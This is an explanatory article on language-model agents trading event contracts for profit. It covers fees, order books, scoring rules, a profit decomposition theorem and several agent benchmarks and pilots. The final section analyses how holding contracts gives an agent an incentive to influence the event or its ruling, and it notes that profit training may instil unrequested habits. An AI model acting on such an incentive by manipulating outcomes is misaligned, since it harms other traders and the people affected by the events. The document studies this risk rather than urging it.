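# Language-model agents trading on real-money prediction markets for profit

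## How prediction markets work and how language-model agents trade on them

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts, each of which pays $1 if a stated future event happens and nothing otherwise. A contract's price serves as a rough probability, so a price of $0.40 corresponds to a chance of about 40%. Economists have long hoped that such prices would make good forecasts. An essay in Asterisk (2026) traces the idea to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices gather knowledge scattered among many people, and to a 2007 statement in which Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that prediction markets could improve public and private decisions. The two exchanges that matter most here are Kalshi, which files its contracts with the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain.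 Each handles billions of dollars a month, most of it on sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections.

People have recently begun using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to trade on prediction markets. Additional software lets a model read prices, search the web and place orders with real money. Researchers had mostly asked such models for probabilities and graded the answers, whereas the owner of a trading agent wants a profit.

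### One trade from purchase to payout

For example, a trader pays $80 for 200 YES contracts, at $0.40 each, on whether tomorrow's high temperature at a particular weather station will pass 80°F. The trader can hold the contracts until the result is known or sell them before then, say at $0.55. The last column of the table deducts Kalshi's trading fee, using a formula explained later.

| What happens | Money received | Profit before fees | Profit after fees |
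|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens (YES) | $200 | +$120 | +$116.64 |
| The event does not happen (NO) | $0 | −$80 | −$83.36 |
| The trader sells early at $0.55 | $110 | +$30 | +$23.17 |

Whether the purchase was a good idea depends on the trader's edge, which is the event's true probability minus the price paid. If the true probability was 55%, each contract was worth 55 cents on average, so the edge was 15 cents per contract and the 200 contracts had an expected profit of $30 before fees. The trader would still have a 45% chance of losing the whole $80. Because nobody can observe the true probability, only the result, a single trade is very weak evidence about whether there was any edge.

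Selling early locks in a $30 profit regardless of the temperature. On Kalshi, a trader exits a position by buying the opposite contract, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Arena*, a live test of trading agents. A NO contract pays $1 if the event does not happen, and 200 of them at $0.45 cost $90. The trader has then paid $170 in total for YES and NO contracts that together pay $200 whatever happens, and the exchange cancels them against each other.

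### The order book, makers, takers and fees

The order book gives more detail than the price on the screen. It lists the standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks), with the quantity at each price. Suppose the book for the temperature contract holds bids for 150 contracts at $0.38 and 300 at $0.37, and asks for 200 at $0.40 and 250 at $0.42. People usually quote the midpoint of the best bid and the best ask, here $0.39, as the market's probability, although no one is offering to trade at that price.

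A maker posts a standing offer and waits for a taker to accept it. The taker pays the gap between bid and ask. The trader who wanted 200 contracts at once was a taker, and the order used up everything on offer at $0.40, so the next buyer has to pay $0.42. That increase is the order's price impact. A taker who wanted 300 contracts would have paid $0.40 for the first 200 and $0.42 for the other 100, about $0.407 on average. Large orders in thin books therefore reduce the trader's expected profit per contract.

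Both exchanges use the same kind of formula to charge takers. In a fee schedule filed with the CFTC in 2022, Kalshi set the fee at 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent, where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars, with no further fee at settlement. The fee for 200 contracts at $0.40 is $3.36, or about 1.7 cents a contract, so a trader who buys at that price and holds to settlement can expect a profit only if the true probability is above roughly 41.7%. The fee is highest at $0.50 and falls as the price approaches $0 or $1. InGame (2026), a trade publication, described the same pattern in a comparison updated in September 2026, though Kalshi sets different fees for some markets. Kalshi also charges makers in some markets, at a rate InGame gives as 0.0175, a quarter of the taker rate. Makers pay this fee only when someone takes their offer, and cancelling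 a standing order is free, according to Kalshi's *Fees*.

Polymarket announced new fee rates starting 20 November 2026. Its formula has the same shape, but the rate now depends on the subject: zero for geopolitics, 0.01 for weather and economics, and 0.05 for sport, finance and elections. The temperature trade would cost 48 cents there. Makers pay nothing, and the busiest earn rebates. Polymarket's *Maker Rebates* puts the threshold for a standard rebate at $200,000 of weighted volume over 30 days, far more than a hobbyist's agent would trade.

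### How each exchange decides who gets paid

Each contract has a resolution source, which is the publication, measurement, official or vote that determines how the contract pays. Exchanges differ in how they rule on the outcome.

Kalshi decides the outcomes of its markets itself. Its *Market Outcomes* explains that the exchange applies the contract's written rules to data from the source those rules specify, and that this takes from one hour to more than twelve hours after the market closes. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* lists the sources as leagues and news organisations for sport, government statistical agencies for economic data, and the National Weather Service for temperatures, as recorded at a specified station. For cryptocurrency prices, Kalshi takes one minute of per-second readings, drops the highest and lowest fifth, and averages the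 rest, which reduces the effect of a momentary spike.

A contract's detailed terms matter to any trader, human or model. The terms of one Kalshi golf contract rank about seven acceptable sources in order and disregard any correction published after the contract expires. Kalshi's *Market FAQs* warns that a market may stay open for trading after the event while the exchange waits for official data. If no value can be found, Kalshi reserves the right to determine the payouts. Contracts normally pay $1 or nothing, but DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports an exception that Kalshi filed in March 2026, after a dispute over an Iran-related contract with about $21.7 million in trading. If the person at the centre of a contract dies, the rule lets the exchange pay out at the last price before the death.

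Polymarket lets outsiders decide most results through a blockchain protocol called UMA. Under the rules in force in late November 2026, anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750. Everyone else then has two hours to dispute it by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A dispute starts a second round with a new proposal. If that proposal is also disputed, there is a debate of 24 to 48 hours, followed by a vote of UMA's token holders that takes about 48 hours more. A disputed market takes four to six days in all. Critics object that large token holders can sway the vote. The Paypers reported that a planned Polymarket token might replace it, but the vote was still in place in November.

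Polymarket settles short-term contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall without this procedure. It compares two time-averaged prices from Chainlink, a data service, and pays "Up" if the later price is equal to or higher than the earlier one.

### One cycle of a language-model agent

*Prediction Arena* gives the clearest public description of how an agent trades. Arcada Labs, the company behind it, gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and added Polymarket in February. All six lost money on Kalshi.

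Every 15 to 45 minutes, the software around the model starts a new cycle. It fetches current prices and settlement rules, records payouts from settled contracts, and assembles a briefing with the agent's cash, open positions (valued at the bid, the price a quick sale would bring), recent results, and a summary of patterns in its wins and losses. The model reads all this as text, and can then search the web and write notes that it will see again in later cycles. Zhang and colleagues limited the agents on Kalshi to 29 series of markets so that every model saw the same opportunities, while the agents on Polymarket could search the whole exchange.

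Suppose the model finds tomorrow's weather forecasts and estimates a 55% chance for the temperature contract. The best ask is $0.40, so the apparent edge is 15 cents, well above the fee. A textbook rule for sizing the order is the Kelly criterion, which maximises the long-run growth of the trader's money. It recommends staking the fraction (q − p) / (1 − p) of one's capital, where p is the contract's price and q is the estimated probability. Here that is 0.15 / 0.60, or a quarter, which is $2,500 from a $10,000 account. Arcada Labs allowed at most 15% of an account in any one market, or $1,500, which would still buy 3,750 contracts at $0.40. The example order book has only 200, because in a thin market the quantity on offer limits the trade well before the model's confidence does.

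The model then issues its order. The software checks that the account can cover it, that the position stays under the cap and that the market is liquid enough, then sends it to the exchange. These agents placed immediate orders, which made them takers, so they paid the gap between bid and ask on each trade. Zhang and colleagues list the agent's output as a decision to buy or sell, with optional reasoning but no stated probability. An agent can therefore make or lose money for weeks without anyone learning its probability estimates, because its trades reveal only whether each estimate was above or below the price.

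Language-model agents differ from ordinary trading bots, which follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. One familiar kind of bot watches bitcoin's price elsewhere and buys on the prediction market before the quotes there catch up. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, such bots were so active on Polymarket's 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts that the exchange introduced fees there, high enough to wipe out the usual margin. Dune, a blockchain-data company, dates Polymarket's first taker fees to 7 January 2026. A language-model agent is far too slow for this kind of trading, but it can read a news story or a contract's small print and respond to a situation that nobody had foreseen. This also means that its owner cannot list in advance everything it might do.

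### Grading a forecast and rewarding a profit

The Brier score is the usual measure of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the model's forecast is 55% and the temperature passes 80°F, its score is (0.55 − 1)², or 0.2025. If the temperature stays below, its score is 0.3025. The market's price of $0.40, read as a 40% forecast, would score 0.36 if the temperature passes 80°F and 0.16 if it stays below.

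The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. A forecaster who believes an event is 55% likely expects a score of 0.2475 from reporting 55%. Reporting 75% instead raises the expected score to 0.2875, which is worse. A score-trained forecaster is a model that developers have trained to state probabilities, using a rule of this kind as the reward. A trader's profit also depends on the price and the number of contracts, which that reward leaves out. With the same 55% estimate, 2 contracts earn $1.20 if the event happens and 200 earn $120.

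"Rewarded by profit" can mean several things, and people who discuss trading agents often don't distinguish between them. An owner may simply tell the model to maximise profit, but how the model interprets that instruction depends on its training. For example, Jake Nesler, a software engineer and amateur trader, had to push his stock-trading agent repeatedly towards riskier trades because it kept drifting to large, safe companies, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*.

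Owners may also run several agents, keep those that made money and drop the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe their benchmark as applying "natural selection pressure", because accurate models gain capital and inaccurate ones lose it. This selection doesn't change the models themselves, and neither does the summary of past wins and losses in the briefing, which they only read as text.

A developer can go further and train the model on profit, using the money made or lost as the reward signal in reinforcement learning. This training adjusts the model's internal parameters so that behavior that earned money becomes more likely. The market then partly shapes the model's habits, including any that nobody asked for. From here on, "profit-seeking agent" means a language-model system that places trades and that someone has instructed, selected or trained to make money. Although the term covers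 all three, we can learn little about the effects of training on profit from an agent that only has a profit instruction in its prompt.

### Who uses trading agents

As of December 2026, the known users are researchers, hobbyists and a few companies with products to sell. According to the Asterisk essay, whose author runs an AI forecasting business, that business was the first to deploy AI forecasters in a prediction market, in January 2024. They traded with play money and beat most human traders, though both claims are the company's own. *Prediction Arena* moved to real money two years later.

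Hobbyists have cheap tools for building trading agents. OpenClaw, an open-source platform, lets people direct an agent through a messaging app. The Los Angeles Times reported that Polymarket and several cryptocurrency exchanges had added interfaces to make trading easier for agents, though it called adoption "nascent". The exchanges have a motive to do this, since their revenue depends on trading volume and bots trade often. Nesler put $30 on Kalshi and told the agent to research sports games and bet on the most likely outcome. That is a poor instruction even for a good forecaster, because betting on the most likely winner loses money on average if the price is too high. The agent did better on bitcoin prices for a while, winning about 60% of its trades, but then lost everything.

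The newest product comes from Public, a New York investing app, which announced agents for trading Kalshi's contracts on 23 September 2026. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that the customer types a request, the AI turns it into fixed rules, and the customer approves them. The rules then run as code that cannot trade outside the chosen conditions. By the distinction drawn earlier, this is a language model that writes an ordinary bot. Its behavior is much more predictable than that of the agents in *Prediction Arena*, but a headline count of "AI agents" would include both.

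Estimates of how much trading is automated are unreliable. Polymarket's trades are visible on a blockchain, so analysts can sort accounts by how fast and how regularly they trade. But this method can mistake a person using a one-tap trading button for a machine, or a language-model agent that trades twice an hour for a person. One owner may also hold many accounts. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of trading that comes from language models.

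Claims of spectacular profit are even weaker evidence. A post on X with 4.7 million views claimed a 5,860% return in two days on Polymarket. Another account, operated by an AI agent, called the claims impossible. Neither post is strong evidence, but the burden of proof is on whoever claims the profit, and even a genuine winning streak would prove little by itself. If 1,000 agents with no edge each make ten bets at even odds, about one of them will win all ten, and its owner is the one likely to post. People with a real edge have good reason to keep quiet about it.

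### Two views of the profit motive

Profit can be seen as a reward for accurate forecasting, because a trader makes money over time only if its probability estimates are more accurate than the market price. It can also be seen as giving the agent a stake in the outcome, because influencing the price, the event or the ruling in its favour pays just as well as predicting them.

A practical reply to the second view is that present agents are too small for it to matter. Zhang and colleagues state that their agents' positions were too small relative to market liquidity to materially influence prices. Such positions are plainly small compared with the exchanges as a whole. Sacra's *Polymarket at $375M/year* puts trading in May 2026 at $16.8 billion on Kalshi and $8.9 billion on Polymarket. But an agent trades in one market at a time, and most markets are tiny. Asterisk found that the median market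 for interpreting economic and political news drew $13,000 of trading by the end of 2025. Six agents with $10,000 each, limited to putting 15% of their money in any one market, could together put $9,000 into such a market if they all reached the same conclusion.

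## The view that trading profit rewards accurate forecasts

A trader who buys contracts at a fair price gains nothing on average, even if the event is almost certain. To make money over many trades, the trader has to recognize when prices are too high or too low. This is the case for treating profit as a better test of a forecaster than a Brier score, since anyone can get a respectable Brier score by copying the market price, but doing so earns nothing.

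*Issues In Information Market Design*, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes prediction markets as a way for a group to get people to collect information on a topic and share it. Conversation would be enough if everyone were open and honest, but that is rare, so a market offers them money instead. Someone who knows that a price is too low can profit by buying, which raises the price and gives everyone else a better estimate.

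Zhang and colleagues base the design of *Prediction Arena* on the same argument. They argue that an agent that buys at $0.99 and wins has shown almost nothing, whereas one that repeatedly buys at $0.20 and wins is right where the crowd is wrong. They conclude that profit is a "strictly harder" test than forecast accuracy.

### Hanson's market maker

In one kind of market, a trader's profit is exactly the difference between two logarithmic scores. A forecast's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A 55% forecast scores ln 0.55, or −0.60, if the event happens and ln 0.45, or −0.80, if it doesn't. Higher scores are better, and the logarithmic score is proper, like the Brier score.

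Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, introduced market scoring rules. The market has one public forecast, and anyone may replace it with their own. A trader who does so receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one. If the trader moves the probability of the outcome that ends up happening from q to p, the profit is

b·log p − b·log q = b·log(p/q)

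where b is a dollar amount that the market's sponsor fixes in advance. From here on, p is the trader's forecast and q is the market price, which reverses the letters in the Kelly formula given earlier.

The trader buys contracts from an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it slightly with each contract it sells. Under the logarithmic rule, moving the price from q to p takes b·[log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))] YES contracts, which cost b·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) in total. If the event happens, each contract pays $1, so the trader's profit after subtracting the cost is b·log(p/q). If it doesn't, the trader loses the cost, so the profit is b·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is the same formula with the probabilities of NO.

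Suppose b is $100 in the temperature contract, and a trader who believes the event has a 55% chance finds the price at $0.40. The trader moves it to $0.55 by buying about 60.6 contracts for $28.77. They gain $31.85 if the event happens and lose $28.77 if it doesn't, so their expected profit is $4.57 if 55% is correct. Their expected profit would be only $2.56 if they stopped at $0.45 and $2.45 if they continued to $0.65, so they do best by moving the price exactly to their own estimate.

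Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, points out that rewarding forecasts with a market scoring rule costs no more for a group than for one person. Each trader pays off the previous trader's score, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the last forecast and the first. If the price starts at $0.50 and the liquidity parameter b is $100, the sponsor can lose at most $100 × log 2, or $69.31, however many people trade. Because the sponsor subsidizes the market, every trader can profit by improving the forecast. On Kalshi or Polymarket, a trader's profit has to come mostly from other traders.

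### Why a Kelly bettor's wealth tracks the log score

The same formula can also be derived from the size of the bet. In the earlier example, with a forecast of 55% and a price of $0.40, a trader following the Kelly criterion bets a quarter of their money on YES. A trader with $10,000 therefore keeps $7,500 and buys 6,250 contracts with the other $2,500. If the event happens, the trader has $13,750, which is the original wealth times 0.55/0.40. If it doesn't, the trader has $7,500, which is the original wealth times 0.45/0.60.

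Each bet therefore multiplies a Kelly bettor's wealth by p/q, where p and q are the probabilities that the bettor and the market gave to what happened. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the logarithm of final wealth over starting wealth equals the bettor's total log score minus the market's, after any number of bets. An average log-score advantage of 0.01 per bet would multiply wealth by about 2.7 over 100 bets, and an average disadvantage of the same size would divide it by the same factor.

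The identity holds only if the trader follows Kelly exactly, fills the whole order at one price and pays no fees. *Prediction Arena* allows at most 15% of an account in any one market, so the identity would not have held for this trade under that cap.

### Why an order book breaks the link

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, although Zhang and colleagues cite Hanson's logarithmic rule as the exchanges' theoretical foundation. Polymarket started with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book. Under Hanson's rule, a sponsor would have to subsidise every market separately, which is impractical for thousands of markets. In an order book, human and automated market makers supply the offers themselves and can change them when news arrives.

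Hanson's formula fixes how fast the price rises as a trader buys. In an order book, that depends on the available offers, and the trader chooses how many to take. Suppose 200 temperature contracts are on offer at $0.40 and the true probability is 45%. Ann estimates exactly 45%, while Bob estimates 55%, which is less accurate than the market price. Either trader would have an expected profit of $10 before fees from buying all 200 contracts. In Hanson's market with b at $100, Ann would have an expected profit of $0.51 from moving the price from $0.40 to her estimate, and Bob would have an expected loss of $1.49 from moving it to his.

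Bob profits because the order book pays traders for being on the right side of the price, in proportion to the number of contracts they hold. It does not penalise him if his forecast overshoots.

### The profit decomposition theorem

Gu and colleagues worked out how much of the link survives in any market, whatever its price impact. They define a "proper" bet for each proper scoring rule and prove that its expected profit has three parts:

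expected profit = score gap + Bregman divergence − liquidity loss

The score gap is the forecaster's expected score minus the market's. Both expectations use the true probabilities, and the market's price is treated as its forecast. The liquidity loss is the extra amount the trader pays because the order moves the price. In the earlier example, the trader paid $122 for 300 contracts that would have cost $120 at $0.40 each, so the liquidity loss was $2.

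The Bregman divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price. To define it, we need the fact that every proper scoring rule comes from a convex (bowl-shaped) function G. Let p and q be lists with one probability per outcome, and let x be a list with 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. The score of p is then

S(p, x) = G(p) + ∇G(p)·(x − p)

where ∇G is the slope of G in each direction, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The divergence is

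D(q, p) = G(q) − G(p) − ∇G(p)·(q − p)

which is the height of the bowl at q above the flat surface that touches it at p. It is zero if the forecast equals the price and positive otherwise. The proper bet buys ∇G(p) − ∇G(q) contracts, and a negative entry means betting against that outcome.

The proof takes a few lines. Write out both scores for the same result and subtract:

S(p, x) − S(q, x) = G(p) − G(q) + ∇G(p)·(x − p) − ∇G(q)·(x − q)

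The definition of the divergence can be rearranged to G(p) − G(q) = −∇G(p)·(q − p) − D(q, p). Substituting this combines the terms that contain ∇G(p), and leaves

S(p, x) − S(q, x) = [∇G(p) − ∇G(q)]·(x − q) − D(q, p)

The term in square brackets is the proper bet, and x − q is what each contract pays minus its price. Their product is the trader's profit if the whole order fills at the starting price. That profit therefore equals the score gap plus the divergence, whatever the result. Averaging over the possible results and subtracting the liquidity loss gives the theorem.

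Gu and colleagues define the Brier score as the sum of the squared errors for both outcomes, negated so that higher is better. The proper bet on each outcome is then 2(p − q). If the forecast p for YES is 0.70 and the price q is $0.60, the trader buys 0.2 YES contracts and bets against 0.2 NO contracts, which amounts to buying 0.4 YES contracts. The divergence is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. The table shows the expected profit for several true probabilities, without fees or price impact.

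| True probability | Score gap | Divergence | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.020 | 0.020 | +0.040 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.020 | +0.020 |
| 0.64 | −0.004 | 0.020 | +0.016 |
| 0.60 | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.55 | −0.040 | 0.020 | −0.020 |

If the true probability is 0.70, the forecaster is exactly right and earns 0.04, half from accuracy and half from divergence. If it is 0.64, the market price is closer to the truth than the forecast is, but the forecaster still earns 0.016. The forecaster beats the market's score only if the true probability is above 0.65, the midpoint between the price and the forecast, but makes money whenever it is above the price.

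Making a profit is harder than getting a good Brier score, because copying the market price can earn a good score but not a profit. Before costs, however, it is easier than beating the market's Brier score, so Zhang and colleagues are only partly right to call profit a strictly harder test. Kalshi's standard fee at $0.60 is about 1.7 cents a contract, which makes profit the harder test only when the forecast and the price differ by less than about 3.4 cents. For example, a buyer at that price breaks even at a true probability of about 0.617, so a forecaster who estimates 0.62 when the true probability is 0.615 is more accurate than the market but still loses money on average.

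Hanson's market is a special case in which the divergence and the liquidity loss cancel. The 60.6 contracts in the earlier example would have cost $24.25 at a constant $0.40, so price impact cost the trader $4.52. The divergence, multiplied by b, is also $4.52. Only the score gap is left, so an overconfident trader like Bob loses there. In a deep order book, the trader keeps most of the divergence.

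### How a better forecaster can lose money

Gu and colleagues prove that the proper bet is essentially the only strategy that has a positive expected profit in every case where the forecaster outscores a sufficiently liquid market. The forecaster can also scale every bet up or down, or add one contract on each outcome, since that set of contracts costs $1 and pays $1.

With a single YES/NO contract, any trader who buys YES when the forecast is above the price and NO when it is below is on the right side, and bet size only affects how much the trader wins or loses. The choice of strategy matters more with three or more outcomes, where a trader can pick the wrong one. Gu and colleagues give two cases in which the forecaster has the better Brier score but loses money.

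| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kelly case:** forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Highest-margin case:** forecast | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Price | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| True probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

In the Kelly case, the bettor spreads the money in proportion to the forecast. Most of it goes on the first outcome, which is far less likely than either the forecast or the market price implies, so the bettor loses 28% on average. The proper Brier bet would have an expected profit of 0.14. The link between Kelly betting and the log score predicts the Kelly bettor's loss, because the forecaster trails the market by 0.64 on the log score despite beating it on the Brier score. Which forecast is more accurate depends on the scoring rule, so a trader who wants a guarantee has to match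 the bet to the rule.

In the highest-margin case, the trader bets only on the outcome with the largest gap between forecast and price. That is the first outcome, with a gap of 0.51 against 0.50 for the second, so the trader pays $0.10 for a contract worth $0.05. The profitable trade was to bet against the second outcome, as the proper bet does, because the market had overpriced it by $0.79.

These examples are extreme, since both the forecaster and the market are badly wrong, but the problem also occurs in practice. Gu and colleagues point to Prophet Arena, an earlier benchmark that three of them helped build, where every agent lost money although several outscored the market.

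### Foresight Arena's case for proper scores

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue that profit is the wrong measure for forecasters because it mixes accuracy with trade timing, position size and risk appetite. An agent can lose money through bad timing even when its probabilities are correct. It can also profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, without knowing anything the market doesn't.

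Their alternative involves no trading. Agents submit sealed probabilities for about seven Polymarket questions per round and reveal them after a deadline. A program on a blockchain then calculates each agent's Brier score and its "Alpha Score", which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. An agent that copies the market price gets an Alpha Score of zero. For a YES/NO contract, the Alpha Score is half the score gap in the theorem, because Gu and colleagues count the error on both outcomes.

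The argument about near-certain events is weaker than it looks, because buying at a fair price of $0.97 has an expected profit of zero at any size. One loss cancels about 32 wins. A short run of results can still easily mislead, since such a trader wins ten times in a row about 74% of the time.

The theorem partly answers the complaint about size. A trader who uses the proper bet turns an accuracy advantage into expected profit, provided that the divergence covers the liquidity loss. The record is also no noisier than the score, because the divergence is known before the event. But we can't infer from a profit that the forecaster was more accurate than the market, as the 0.64 example shows. To check that, we need the forecast behind each trade, which *Prediction Arena* did not require its agents to state.

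Suppose the market price is exactly right and an agent forecasts the price plus random noise. Its score gap is then negative by the full amount of the divergence. The two cancel, so the agent's expected profit before costs is zero, the same as if it copied the price and never traded. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe two of the five models they tested, Grok 4.1 and GLM 4.7, as tracking the market with added noise. Their Alpha Score counts this noise as worse forecasting, whereas a profit record would show only fees and spreads.

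Timing is harder to deal with. Gu and colleagues extend the theorem to a trader who adjusts the position after every price change and may sell before the result. The next market price then replaces the true probability in the score gap, so the trader makes money by predicting where the price will go next, whether or not it is moving towards the true probability. Profit from selling early is therefore evidence of skill at forecasting the market, which may have little to do with skill at forecasting the event. Gu and colleagues' guarantees cover only expected profit and do not address risk.

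Proper scores also need a lot of data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an Alpha Score of 0.02 takes about 350 predictions, and 0.01 takes about 1,400, if forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points. They ran 50 rounds from January to April 2026, with roughly 350 predictions per agent. The highest scores were +0.0049 for Claude Opus 4.5, +0.0041 for GPT-5.2 and +0.0034 for Gemini 3 Pro, none of which is distinguishable from zero. A few weeks of profit from trades of varying size will usually be even weaker evidence of whether a model beats the market than a proper score over 350 predictions.

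### Tests on AI forecasts

Gu and colleagues tested their theory on 94,453 forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt, each covering at least 600 resolved events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They simulated trades at the actual bid and ask prices but assumed that the trades did not move prices. The table shows the Brier bet's results as a percentage of the money spent, with letters marking prompt variants.

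| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return | 95% interval for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | +27.4 to +50.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | +16.7 to +42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 | +14.4 to +41.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | +2.3 to +33.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 | −7.8 to +7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (A) | −50.4 | +45.3 | −5.1 | −11.5 to +1.4 |

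Five of the 18 agents forecast more accurately than the market, and all five made a clear profit, which supports the view that trading profit rewards accuracy. But five of the 13 that forecast less accurately than the market also had positive returns, though only GPT-5.5 (B)'s was statistically clear. GPT-5.5 made 7.3% with prompt C and lost 0.2% with prompt D.

Even for the five accurate forecasters, between 58% and 70% of the return came from divergence. A forecaster with exactly correct probabilities would get half its return from each part, as in the worked example. The higher share suggests that these models correctly judged whether the price was too high or too low but overestimated by how much.

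The method of sizing bets made a large difference to returns. With forecasts from Gemini 3.1 Pro (B), the Brier bet returned 30 percentage points more than betting the same amount on every market, and 39 points more than bets that shrink as the disagreement grows. With forecasts from the weaker forecasters, its advantage over simple rules mostly disappeared.

Full Kelly betting wiped out many models' accounts, but if Gu and colleagues' code follows their printed formula, part of the collapse comes from oversized NO bets rather than from Kelly's rule. When YES costs q and the forecast probability is p, the usual Kelly stake on NO is (q − p)/q of wealth, which can never exceed the whole. Gu and colleagues give the formula |p − q|/(1 − q) for every bet and allow borrowing when it exceeds 1. In one market on rainfall in Dallas, YES cost $0.98 and the model's forecast was 22%, so the usual formula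 stakes 78% of wealth on NO, while theirs stakes 38 times wealth.

Another experiment supports Foresight Arena's objection. Gu and colleagues created four artificial forecasters with identical Brier scores on the same markets and the same betting rule. When all four were less accurate than the market by the same amount, one lost 30% and another lost 77%. When all four were more accurate, returns ranged from 38% to 49%. The forecasters lost money when they were less accurate than the market and made money when they were more accurate, but the size of the profit or loss was a poor measure of accuracy because it also depended on how far each one's forecasts were from the market price and where its errors fell.

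### The Kalshi pilot

Gu and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the model used web search to estimate probabilities, and a program placed the orders using the version of the Brier bet that adjusts positions as prices move. The agent traded only contracts due to close in 2 to 14 days. The team excluded contracts on what public figures would say, which language models forecast badly, and removed a contract on the month's top AI model because the contract's rules didn't name a ranking.

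The account grew to $360.67, a return of 80.33% after $26.31 in fees. The agent made 1,605 forecasts and placed 396 orders in 129 markets, and 236 of those orders filled. It won 50.9% of the time, and the account's worst decline was 15.7%. The Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by volatility, was 3.35, with a 90% interval from 0.90 to 6.12.

This is weak evidence of lasting skill, and Gu and colleagues present it only as a check that the strategy can stay profitable after real fees and spreads. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls to 24.2%, so a few trades produced most of the profit. A $200 account is also too small to show much about price impact. Co-author Nicole Kagan works for Kalshi, which earns fees when agents trade. The team published the trading history, so others can check it.

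The individual trades are more informative than the total. One contract asked whether the US president would sign any executive order between 19 and 25 April. The market put the chance at 66%. An order in the news had been signed on 18 April, a day too early to count, so the model cut its estimate to 31%. The agent bought NO at $0.37, the president signed no orders that week, and the agent made $19.23 on that market. This trade fits the accuracy view, since the agent corrected a mistake that other traders had made.

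Another contract depended on whether the US petroleum reserve would be above 415 million barrels. The government had announced a large release of oil, so YES was trading at $0.12. The model worked out that the official report gives the reserve's level as of 7 a.m. on Fridays, before the first shipments could count. The agent bought 81 YES contracts and sold them the next day at $0.87, gaining $60.75. It profited by forecasting the reported figure, though it had no better view than other traders of how much oil would leave the reserve. These trades took place from 28 to 31 March, before the stated dates of the pilot, so it is unclear whether the total includes them.

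## The view that trading profit gives an agent a stake in the outcome

If the Gemini agent had held its petroleum-reserve contracts to settlement, they would have paid out as long as the reported figure stayed above 415 million barrels, even if the reason was a delayed shipment or a mistake in the report.

The formula for expected profit makes the point general. A trader who buys N YES contracts at price q, when the event's true probability is t, has an expected profit before fees of

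N × (t − q)

A trader with no forecasting edge who buys N contracts at a fair price, and then raises the probability t that they pay by d, has an expected profit of N × d. This profit looks the same in the account balance as a good forecaster's. Anyone who holds contracts therefore gains by making them pay, and the gain grows with the number held. This applies to an employee who bets on her own project's deadline as much as to a language model, and it doesn't depend on bad intentions.

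### The same influence under a Brier score

Suppose instead that a score-trained forecaster states a probability r. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

t(1 − r)² + (1 − t)r²

If the true probability rises by d after the forecast, the expected score changes by (1 − r)²d − r²d, which simplifies to

(1 − 2r) × d

The change is at most d in either direction, and it is zero at r = 0.5, where the forecaster scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. A trader with N YES contracts gains N × d dollars, and N has no fixed limit.

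A forecaster and a trader can also have opposite incentives. A Brier score rewards forecasters for making their own predictions come true, so someone who forecast 20% benefits from making the event less likely. Preventing it altogether improves the expected score from 0.16 to 0.04. A trader who controls the same event, priced at $0.20, earns far more by buying YES contracts and causing it than by buying NO contracts and preventing it. Spending $1,500 on YES contracts would pay $7,500, a profit of $6,000, while spending the same amount on NO contracts at $0.80 would pay $1,875, a profit of $375.

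The comparison also depends on how much someone pays for the forecaster's score. If a client pays $1,000 for each one-point improvement in Brier score, a forecaster who said 20% would gain $60 on average by making the event ten percentage points less likely, and a client who paid more would create a larger incentive. But the client sets that rate in advance, while a trader chooses the position size N and can make it large after noticing that an outcome is easy to influence.

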